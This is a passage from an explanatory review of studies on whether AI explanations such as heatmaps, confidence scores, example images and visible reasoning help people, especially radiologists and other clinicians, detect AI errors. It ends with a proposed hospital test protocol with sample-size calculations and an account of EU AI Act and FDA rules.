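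On a five-point scale, the median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 without explanations, 4 with placebo explanations and 5 with real ones. On most of the other questions, the placebo and real groups had the same median. When the app recommended salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four of the ten people in each of the other groups did.

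With ten people per group, these differences could be due to chance, and Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests. The placebo explanations also had some content. One told users that they would get the best result from the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in the placebo group who picked the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to that promise rather than to the mere presence of an explanation.

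Later placebo experiments had mixed results, according to the summary in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025). In one, placebo explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. In another, they raised trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, participants guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations.

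People can also welcome explanations without acting on them. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested software that helps plan nurses' shifts. Explanations drew participants' gaze, and four participants linked them to being more willing to follow the AI's advice. But explanations did not significantly change how much advice people accepted, how confident they were in their decisions, or how they scored the system on a trust questionnaire. The evidence that any reason is enough to persuade people is therefore weak, and weakest for important decisions.

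### Bad explanations do little damage

Developers hope that a strange heatmap will make people suspicious. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested this in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* by asking 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. Most groups saw a neural network's prediction of the age, and some also saw one of three kinds of heatmap. The sound heatmaps came from the network that made the prediction and mostly marked the eyes and facial lines.

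The spurious heatmaps came from a different network. The researchers had trained it on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age, so its heatmaps often marked the background as well as the face. The random heatmaps did not come from any network and marked patches near the edge of the picture. Every group saw the same predictions, so any difference between groups would have to come from the heatmaps.

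| What people saw | Average error, in years | Rating of the explanations, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Prediction | 8.4 | – |
| Prediction and sound heatmap | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and spurious heatmap | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and random heatmap | 8.7 | 4.71 |
| Prediction from "Pat", an AI with a name and a face | 8.0 | – |

Seeing the AI's prediction made people more accurate, but none of the heatmaps made a further statistically significant difference. People who saw random heatmaps rated them only 0.66 points lower than others rated the sound ones. Giving the AI a name and a cartoon face, with a reminder that it wasn't perfect, brought people's average error to the same level as the best heatmaps did.

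Chu and colleagues also measured the distance between a person's guess and the AI's prediction. They call this trust, though it is a measure of reliance. No heatmap had a significant effect on it, even when the prediction was poor. But the confidence intervals are wide enough to include substantial effects. Sound heatmaps could have moved guesses about 1.1 years closer to the prediction, and random ones could have moved them about 1.5 years further away.

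The ratings are not as bad as they look. The question covered both how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable, and a patch of colour on a wall can seem easy to understand but not reasonable. Ignoring a bad heatmap was also often sensible here, because the prediction next to it came from a good network. One person wrote that the AI recognised faces poorly, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". Others noticed nothing wrong or said little about the heatmaps.

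This experiment shows that people don't reliably trust an AI less when its explanation is bad, but it doesn't show that explanations raise trust. Kaur and colleagues also found that people didn't reliably penalize bad explanations when they rearranged the labels on their plots. If good explanations sometimes raise trust and bad ones seldom lower it, adding explanations will tend to raise average trust, whatever their quality.

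### Explaining a claim makes it more believable

An explanation may also persuade by getting the reader to imagine that the AI is right. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews experiments in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after they had to explain or imagine it. Koehler argues that people who explain a claim temporarily assume it is true, look at how well it fits the evidence, and then judge the claim by that fit.

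The effect is known as explanation bias. The psychologist Edward Hirt describes experiments in which people who had explained how a hypothetical event might happen rated it as more likely than people who had not. A doctor who looks at a marked shadow and asks how it could be pneumonia is doing something similar. To weigh the diagnosis fairly, the doctor would also have to ask how the shadow could be heart failure, but the heatmap does not prompt that question.

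The comparison is limited because these people made up their own explanations, while users of an AI system read ones they didn't write. Tešić and Hahn, who study how explanations affect belief in what a source says, treat the effect as more general. They write that providing an explanation consistently increases confidence in what it explains, and that people believe some explanations more readily because of features such as simplicity.

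Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, looked for this effect in six radiologists. The radiologists judged 36 small lung growths (nodules) and saw a model's estimate of how likely each was to be cancer. For a third of the nodules, they saw only the estimate. For another third, they also saw the model's scores for features such as roundness and edge sharpness, and for the rest they saw the scores and example images too. The model was wrong about half the nodules, far more often than in normal use.

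The radiologists were fairly confident in the model's output when it was right, however much explanation they saw, but when it was wrong, their confidence tended to rise with the amount of explanation. They also judged the nodules less accurately when a wrong estimate came with both scores and images. Scores alone made little difference to accuracy, although five of the six radiologists said the scores helped.

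Koehler's account would predict this pattern, because an explanation can raise trust in a wrong estimate more than in one the radiologist already agrees with. But six readers are too few for a firm conclusion. Each type of display showed different nodules, so some of the wrong estimates may just have been harder to recognise. The radiologists also saw flat slices instead of the three-dimensional scans they normally use, which may have made them more willing to defer to the AI.

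A larger body of data comes from answers written by language models. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether a model's answers were correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations also made them more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. This result fits Koehler's account, but it also fits a simpler one, that people may take length as a sign of effort or knowledge without imagining anything.

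### Feeling that one understands

People often think they understand things better than they do. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Participants rated their understanding lower after they had to write out, step by step, how the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

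Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people without technical training who used SHAP charts to work out how a model behaved. They ran one study with 40 people and another with 107 online workers. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined it. An explanation that gives people a false sense of understanding could make them trust the AI more than they should. Chromik and colleagues measured understanding, not trust, so their result doesn't show whether this happens.

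*The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the second step. Its 160 participants judged AI systems that answered questions about pictures. Participants always saw the pictures in colour, but the researchers secretly gave the systems some of them in black and white. They used only pictures for which a system answered correctly when given the colour version and wrongly when given the black-and-white one. Half the participants saw only the answers, and the other half also saw a written explanation.

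Explanations raised participants' ratings of a system's competence, whether its answers were right or wrong, and did not help them notice that it couldn't see colour. Some explanations should have revealed the problem. One system was shown a black-and-white image of a summer lawn and answered "fall", explaining that the trees were green and the grass was dry. It had no information about colour, but it had learned to produce the kind of sentence people write.

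Higher trust isn't always misplaced, though. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reports an experiment with 102 people in which those who saw explanations trusted the AI more (3.56 against 3.17) and felt they understood it better (3.84 against 3.67). They also answered more questions correctly (74% against 68%). So a feeling of understanding can accompany either better or worse decisions, and researchers can't tell which from the feeling alone.

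### Pictures that look scientific

A heatmap on a scan looks like the coloured brain images in popular science articles, and psychologists once thought those images were persuasive on their own. McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing Is Believing*, gave people short articles with faulty reasoning. One argued that watching television improves mathematical ability because both activities use the same part of the brain. People rated the reasoning more highly when the article came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart or no picture.

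*On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) repeated the test in ten experiments with almost 2,000 people and found that brain images had little or no effect.

The heatmap experiments give the idea no more support. Chu and colleagues' random heatmaps produced no detectable shift in people's guesses toward the AI's, though they should have if a scientific-looking picture were enough to raise trust. Kayser and colleagues' readers gave heatmaps their lowest average ranking. This explanation has the least evidence of all the proposed causes.

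### Checking takes effort

People may also accept a plausible explanation because checking it isn't worth the trouble. Suppose q is the chance that the AI is wrong, v is what catching an error would be worth to the reader, and c is the cost of checking. If a check always finds the error, it pays when

q × v > c

If an AI is wrong once in 20 cases and a reader would give up ten minutes to avoid an error, checking the AI's answer is worthwhile only if it takes less than 30 seconds. A circuit-board worker with a reference photograph can check that quickly, but a doctor may need another test. A plausible explanation can also make an error seem less likely, so that checking looks less worthwhile than it is.

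*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. How much they over-relied on it depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money they could earn. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many other experiments found no benefit because their explanations saved people too little effort.

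This account explains why heatmaps helped in the Siemens factory, and why most of Spillner and colleagues' participants missed an instruction hidden in an explanation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) similarly describes earlier work in which people believed long, plausible texts without closely checking their accuracy or consistency. But anyone can confirm the answer to a maze by following the path, and few medical explanations allow such a check. The account is also about reliance, which differs from trust because someone can skip a check out of laziness without trusting the AI more.

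### Wrong scores for job applicants

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, let participants check for the AI's errors on the same page and still found no benefit. They asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job in insurance and finance. For each applicant, participants saw a CV and an AI's estimate of how well the person fitted the job, from 0% to 100%. Three estimates were accurate, and three were 40 percentage points too low.

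Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five qualifications, such as work experience and English, had raised or lowered the estimate. When the estimate was wrong, so were the bars. One chart showed an applicant's final grade and English counting against them, although the CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. The researchers expected people to notice such contradictions and become more suspicious.

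People noticed the errors to some extent, with or without charts. They found the wrong estimates more surprising than the accurate ones and trusted the AI less after seeing them. Their own ratings differed from the AI's by 27 points on average when it was wrong and by 15 when it was right. But people who had charts stayed closer to the wrong estimates (p = 0.003), by roughly three points, judging from the published correlations, and the charts did not make those estimates more surprising. The charts made no difference when the estimates were accurate.

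The charts did not increase people's stated trust in the AI either, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the harm. They did make people feel they understood the AI better, with ratings rising from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale.

Hunsicker and colleagues think the charts persuaded people either just by being there or by making them feel they understood. The layout may also have contributed, since participants saw the bars before the estimate and a row of low bars may have led them to expect a low number. Showing the explanation first also increased deference in the skin study that Zewe describes.

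The difference is small, and it comes from an analysis the researchers added after their main predictions about explanations had failed. Only about 40% of the participants had ever selected job applicants, but those with experience showed no clear sign of responding differently.

### Security specialists who trusted the AI less

Explanations can also lower trust. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) studied 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge who worked with an AI to decide which internet domains to block as malicious. Those who saw explanations reported lower trust afterwards. Participants' comments suggest that they had their own criteria for a malicious domain, and that seeing how the AI distinguished malicious domains from harmless ones made them doubt the AI.

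This is evidence against the idea that any reason raises trust. Specialists who know what a good reason looks like can judge an AI's reason to be poor, as some of the sonographers in Nicolson and colleagues' study may have done. The melanoma system's explanations, which did raise trust, used reasons from a list that dermatologists already used. Explanations may therefore raise experts' trust mainly when they are plausible to the expert, meaning that they resemble what an expert would say.

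Although the security specialists trusted the AI less, they performed no better with explanations than without. General doubt about an AI does little to help people who can't tell which of its answers to question.

### Text that looks like reasoning

Many language models now write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and some products show users these steps or a summary of them. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this text encourages people to defer to the AI. They also point to evidence that the steps don't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

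They argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a program seem like someone who is thinking. Seeming to think isn't enough to make people defer, since most people can think and nobody would ask just anyone to calculate a drug dose. People defer when they also believe the thinker knows more than they do, and Lack and colleagues think decades of publicity about superhuman machines have encouraged that belief. Readers can then rely on the AI's reasons instead of weighing the evidence themselves.

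They illustrate this with a study of an older kind of explanation. Some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts, and instead of rejecting it, some commented that "the model must know something I don't". Readers who think this way blame their own ignorance, so even an absurd explanation can't alert them to an error. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study could have reasoned this way about the coloured collarbones, but nobody asked them.

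Lack and colleagues also cite a finding that people click through to check the sources of Google's AI summaries less than 1% of the time. This is weaker support, since people may skip the check simply because it takes effort and little depends on the answer.

The paper contains no new experiment, and it says that a chain of thought doesn't necessarily increase deference. Even so, it makes the strong proposal that people stop asking models to give users reasons for their answers. Testing this would require comparing the same answers with and without the visible steps, separately for right and wrong answers. However, the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study did best with step-by-step reasoning.

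## How to design and test explanations for catching errors

Designers who would rather improve explanations than drop them, as Lack and colleagues propose, have tried changing when people see the AI's advice, how much effort they must make to see it, and what the explanation contains. Each change has a drawback, and researchers have tested several only on lay people.

### Judging the case before seeing the AI

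The simplest measure is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. The AI's output was a confidence score for each finding, with a red triangle beside any score of 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output immediately. The other eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis, which they could then change. Neither group saw a heatmap, so the study tests only the effect of the order.

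When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgment first. The researchers separately analyzed the findings they expected radiologists to disagree about least, where the correct answers were most reliable. When the AI was wrong about these findings, radiologists who judged first were accurate 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, those who judged first were accurate 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others.

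Judging first therefore seems to lower accuracy slightly when the AI's advice is right and raise it by more when the advice is wrong. On these figures, it would raise average accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, but this AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. The differences could also be due to chance, since the study was too small to detect effects of this size reliably.

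The radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's advice mostly ignored it. They changed 70 of their 10,560 judgements, including about one in twenty of those that conflicted with the AI's flags. Judging first may work by making people stick to their first answer, whether the advice is good or bad. But it doesn't always have that effect. The radiologists in Pesapane and colleagues' study gave up a third of their correct ratings when they saw a wrong one afterwards.

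### Prompts that force people to think

Recording a judgement first is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose.

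In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing steps on 199 online participants. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI, correct for 75% of the meals, suggested replacements and explained them by estimating how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. Some participants saw the suggestions and explanations immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or answer first and then revise.

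| | No AI | AI and explanation | AI, explanation and forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing steps more than tripled error detection, but people working without AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. Average accuracy hardly changed. The AI was right on three quarters of the meals, and the figures imply that accuracy on those fell from roughly 72% to 67% with the forcing steps, which cancelled the gain on the rest. The three steps worked about equally well. Everyone who had the AI could also get its explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations themselves did harm.

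People rated the system as more complex when it included a forcing step (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that let its doctors choose the design might lose the protection against AI errors.

The benefit also varied with how much people enjoy thinking hard, which the team measured with a short questionnaire. Among those who enjoy it, forcing steps cut the rate of following wrong advice from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance.

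The participants were lay people replacing ingredients, and doctors may respond differently to a prompt they see fifty times a day. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites research in which forcing functions may have made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only when this is likely to change the outcome. Software would then need a way to pick those cases, such as the unusual inputs that triggered the red warning in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment-pricing experiment.

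### Explanations that people can check

Forcing people to study an explanation helps only if it can show them whether the answer is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. The paper argues that it hardly matters for this purpose whether the explanation faithfully describes how the model works, though that may matter for finding faults in the model.

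Their evidence is a table of 29 tests of whether AI explanations lead to complementary performance, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. They judged that the explanations in 24 of the tests did not let people verify the AI's answer. Three of those 24 appeared to show complementary performance, but people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the other five tests, which included Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes and several question-answering tasks, people could check the answer, and the teams did better than either the person or the AI alone.

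The match may look closer than it is, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as checkable after the results were published and could have classified borderline cases to fit. The Siemens factory experiment is a fairer test because Senoner and colleagues ran it later. In that experiment, most of the workers who could check a heatmap against a reference photograph beat the AI.

Checking can also work in only one direction. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that runs through a wall does not prove that it has none. Müller and colleagues' chocolate inspectors made this kind of mistake with misplaced boxes.

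Fok and Weld count medicine among the fields where explanations usually don't let people verify an AI's answer, but some medical answers are easier to check than others. Lines drawn on a chest X-ray can't settle whether a shadow is pneumonia, but they can help a doctor check whether the heart is enlarged. Doctors commonly call an adult's heart enlarged when it is more than half as wide as the chest, so an AI that reports an enlarged heart could draw one line across the heart and another across the chest. A doctor could see in seconds whether the lines were in the right places.

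### Labelled examples for comparison

X-rays of other patients may be the closest thing to a reference photograph for a shadow on an X-ray. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed doctors the AI's diagnosis with four X-rays that physicians had confirmed as examples of that disease, so the doctors could compare them with the patient's X-ray.

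The 69 participants, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays by choosing from 14 options. They had a different kind of help on each set of three X-rays, and the AI was right on two thirds of all the X-rays.

| Correct diagnoses | No AI | AI only | AI and heatmap | AI and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 45% | 64% | 65% | 69% |
| When the AI was wrong | 24% | 27% | 25% | 27% |

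Solomon and colleagues say that showing examples gave the highest overall accuracy, 70%, but that figure covers only the cases where the AI was right, and examples made no difference when it was wrong. Weighting the two sets of cases by how often the AI was right gives an overall accuracy of about 55% with examples and 52% with the AI's diagnosis alone.

A likely reason is that the examples illustrate whatever disease the AI names. If it wrongly names a mass, the doctor sees four real masses and no examples of other diseases. Showing examples of the second most likely disease beside them might help more, but this experiment did not test that.

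The study was also a weak test of error detection. With 69 doctors, each shown about one wrong AI diagnosis per kind of help, the true figure for examples could be from 12% to 43%. Without AI, the doctors diagnosed so few of these X-rays correctly that wrong advice had few correct answers to change.

When the AI's advice was correct, the radiologists were right about 65% of the time with examples, 60% with the AI alone and 50% with heatmaps. Doctors who felt unsure were right about 30% of the time with examples, 15% with the AI alone and 10% with heatmaps. These subgroups are small, and the paper reports no significance tests for the differences.

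### Showing how sure the AI is

An AI can also warn people by giving its confidence in each answer. This is useful only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that when the AI gives 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. In Chapagai and colleagues' X-ray data, confidence was a better guide to errors than heatmaps, but still only a modest one.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Some saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these numbers were accurate and gave participants enough training and background statistics to perform about as well as the model.

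Showing people the model's confidence scores led them to rely on it more when it was more confident, as intended, but their decisions did not become more accurate. Suppose the model and the person are each right on 55% of the cases where the model's confidence is low. Knowing that its confidence is low then doesn't help, because the person has no better answer to switch to. Zhang and colleagues conclude that for decisions to improve, people must know something that makes up for the model's errors. In a second experiment, explanations of individual predictions had no noticeable effect on whether people trusted the correct ones.

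Experts may have that extra knowledge, but they have to act on the warning. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study trusted the melanoma system equally whether it labelled its evidence as strong or weak. Calibration can also fail when a model moves to a new hospital, so each hospital would have to check the calibration on its own patients.

### Evidence for and against each answer

The designs so far all present one answer, which people accept or reject. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which need not recommend anything. It helps the user narrow down the options, then gives the evidence for and against any option the user wants to consider. In the pneumonia example, a doctor could also ask for the evidence for and against heart failure. This addresses the problem Koehler identified, that people who explain one possibility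 neglect the others.

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested part of the idea on 302 online participants who judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price. The software gave each fact about a house a weight:

weight of evidence = log [ P(fact | high price) / P(fact | not high price) ]

If 60% of expensive houses and 20% of other houses have excellent construction, excellent construction has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. A fact that is rarer among expensive houses than among others has a negative weight.

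One group saw the AI's answer with the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the answer, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices, also without the answer. The AI's answer was wrong for half the houses.

| | AI's answer and its evidence | Its evidence, answer hidden | Evidence for all prices, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
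| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

People who saw the evidence for every price made the best judgements overall and took no longer than the others. But when an AI is wrong half the time, anything that makes people agree with it less will look helpful. On these figures, if an AI is right more than about 76% of the time, hiding its answer causes more mistakes than it prevents.

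The evidence also comes from the same model as the wrong answer. For one expensive house, the software showed only positive evidence for a medium price and strong evidence against a high one. Everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium.

A later paper, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), found no benefit from evaluative AI in an experiment with 375 people in Germany. They estimated the chance that each of four individuals had an above-average income. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated chance and the truth (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. People with evaluative AI, who could press two buttons to see the evidence for and against, scored 0.230, compared with 0.173 for those who saw only the AI's estimate and 0.200 for those with no help. These differences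 could be due to chance. Evaluative AI also took people about 52 seconds per decision instead of 41.

The two experiments differ in ways that could matter. The income study let people decide whether to look at the evidence, offered two options instead of three, and did not report separate results for cases where the AI was wrong. Miller intended evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions, and neither study used experts. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes software that applies the method to photographs of skin, so it could be tested with dermatologists.

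### A test protocol

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether heatmaps help its doctors catch the errors of a chest X-ray AI. It could randomly assign doctors to four groups:

| What the group sees | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| X-ray only | How many of these cases doctors get right by themselves |
| X-ray and AI diagnosis | What the AI's advice does without an explanation |
| X-ray, diagnosis and heatmap | What the heatmap adds |
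| X-ray, diagnosis and uninformative heatmap | Whether the heatmap's content matters |

A study could show one group of doctors an uninformative heatmap, such as one from another patient's X-ray. If they trust the AI as much and catch as many errors as doctors who see the real heatmap, then doctors are responding to the presence of a heatmap rather than to what it marks. Chu and colleagues used random heatmaps this way, but few studies of medical experts have included such a group.

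Most of the AI's errors in the test should be ones it made on its own, which the hospital can find by running the AI on old cases with known diagnoses. Only these errors show what the heatmaps look like when the AI fails. Researchers can deliberately add rare but dangerous errors, provided that the same faulty calculation produces both the diagnosis and the heatmap, which may not have been the case in Pesapane and colleagues' study. The test needs to include both missed diseases and false alarms, and to show heatmaps under the same rules as the real product.

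A test with a realistic error rate would be very long, so researchers usually include extra errors. Doctors who see an error in every third case may become suspicious, so Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions. The hospital should report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, then average the two, weighted by the AI's real error rate. Otherwise the average will reflect the test's higher error rate.

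If the same doctors work both with and without heatmaps, half should start with them and half without. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) balanced the order for 16 clinicians and trainees, with some using the AI before making their own analysis and the others after.

Studies should also report results separately by reader experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. An average over all nine readers would have hidden this difference. Each group made only 30 of these readings with AI, so the pattern needs confirming.

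A test needs to report trust and confidence separately from accuracy because they can change for reasons unrelated to the image. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their readings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Those who changed the BI-RADS category gave various reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

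Questions like these should come after the cases, or go to different people. *From Evidence to Decision* recruited a separate group to explain their choices in writing, because having to give reasons makes people think harder and can change their decisions.

A single session also can't show how doctors will perform after a year of using the AI. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions, so they may not learn an AI's weaknesses through use. Repeating part of the test later would show whether the hospital's doctors had learned them.

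### How many readers a test needs

Suppose doctors catch 60% of the AI's errors without heatmaps, and the hospital wants to be able to detect a fall to 50%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm (two-sided) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of independent judgements in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5] / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The term in square brackets measures how much individual judgements vary, and the last term is the square of the difference to be detected.

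Judgements by the same doctor are not independent, because some doctors catch more errors than others. With m judgements per doctor and a correlation of r between them, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

If each doctor judges ten errors and the correlation is 0.1, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Each group then needs about 730 judgements, or 73 doctors, so the four groups need about 290 doctors in total.

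These are all judgements of cases the AI got wrong. If the AI gets one case in five wrong, each doctor has to read 50 cases to see ten errors. Detecting a fall of 5 points instead of 10 would take about four times as many judgements. Most of the reader studies described so far were far too small to detect either.

A study needs far fewer doctors if each one works both with and without heatmaps, because differences in skill then cancel out. Under the same assumptions, about 35 doctors would be enough, each judging ten errors with heatmaps and ten different ones without. That estimate assumes heatmaps affect all doctors similarly, but the sonographers in Nicolson and colleagues' study responded in very different ways, so it would be sensible to recruit more.

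The calculation also treats the errors as interchangeable. If all the doctors judge the same ten errors, the result may depend on which ten were chosen, as with the five errors in the Siemens experiment. Spreading many different errors across the doctors makes the result apply more widely.

To show that heatmaps are safe, a hospital should decide beforehand how large a fall in error detection it would tolerate, say 5 points, and approve the heatmaps only if the confidence interval excludes a larger fall. Failing to find harm is not enough to show that they are safe.

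### What regulators ask for

Neither EU nor US law requires heatmaps. Two of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems relate to explanations. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its known limitations and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. They must also cover any features that help explain the system's output.

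Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limitations, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and override it. Developers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. The article sets no target for how many errors people must catch, so a company could probably argue that a warning in the manual is enough. A test like the one above would be much better evidence of effective oversight.

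Neither article applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The 2027 date is for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. The 2028 date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

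In the US, explanations can affect whether software counts as a medical device. Federal law exempts some software that gives health professionals recommendations, provided they can independently review the basis for those recommendations and need not rely mainly on them. In its guidance on applying this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (revised in January 2026), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises developers to describe in plain language how the software works, what data it was built on and how well it performed in validation.

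In the 2022 version of the guidance, the FDA treated software that gives a single recommendation as a device, partly out of concern about automation bias. Under the revised version, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules on such software if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that analyses medical images can't use the exemption, so adding a heatmap does not exempt an X-ray product from device regulation.

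The exemption rests on the idea that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation can judge it independently. But the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study approved of their model's faults even though they could see the basis for its predictions.

### Verification instead of explanation

Some researchers think better design won't fix the problems with explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026), a position paper by nearly 50 researchers from universities and technology companies, proposes replacing after-the-fact explanations with verification. Qualified experts would systematically test an AI's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the system on that basis, without needing to claim to know why it gave a particular answer.

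They argue that such explanations face a dilemma. A heatmap or SHAP chart is a simpler stand-in for a model too complex to follow. If the stand-in matched the model exactly, people could understand the model itself and wouldn't need an explanation. Otherwise, the stand-in is unfaithful, or nobody knows how faithful it is.

The dilemma shows that such explanations are incomplete, but an incomplete explanation can still be useful, as the factory heatmaps were. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can make people worse at correcting a model, as happened when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people the model's whole formula. This result doesn't contradict Afroogh and colleagues, whose argument covers only after-the-fact explanations meant to build users' trust, not models that people can read directly. Still, it suggests that lack of faithfulness is not the main reason people miss errors.

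Verification through testing can show that an AI is right for 90% of patients, and even that it does worse for those over 80, but not whether it is right for a particular patient. The doctor treating that patient still has to decide, and certification might make the doctor less inclined to question the AI. Fok and Weld use "verification" to mean a person checking a single answer, and a hospital could want both kinds.

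Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy skepticism in AI*, argue for keeping visual explanations but changing their purpose. They write that their field, visualisation research, set out to increase trust because it assumed people would be reluctant to use AI. They now think many people trust AI too much, and they want displays that encourage doubt where it is warranted without putting people off AI altogether.

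Their own experience shows how hard that may be. Marai's group built software that predicts outcomes for cancer patients and shows a gallery of the most similar earlier patients, much like the examples in Solomon and colleagues' study. The clinicians who helped build the software liked the gallery, but wider audiences neither used it nor saw its value. In 2025, the group noticed clinicians trusting predictions that the group knew were wrong.
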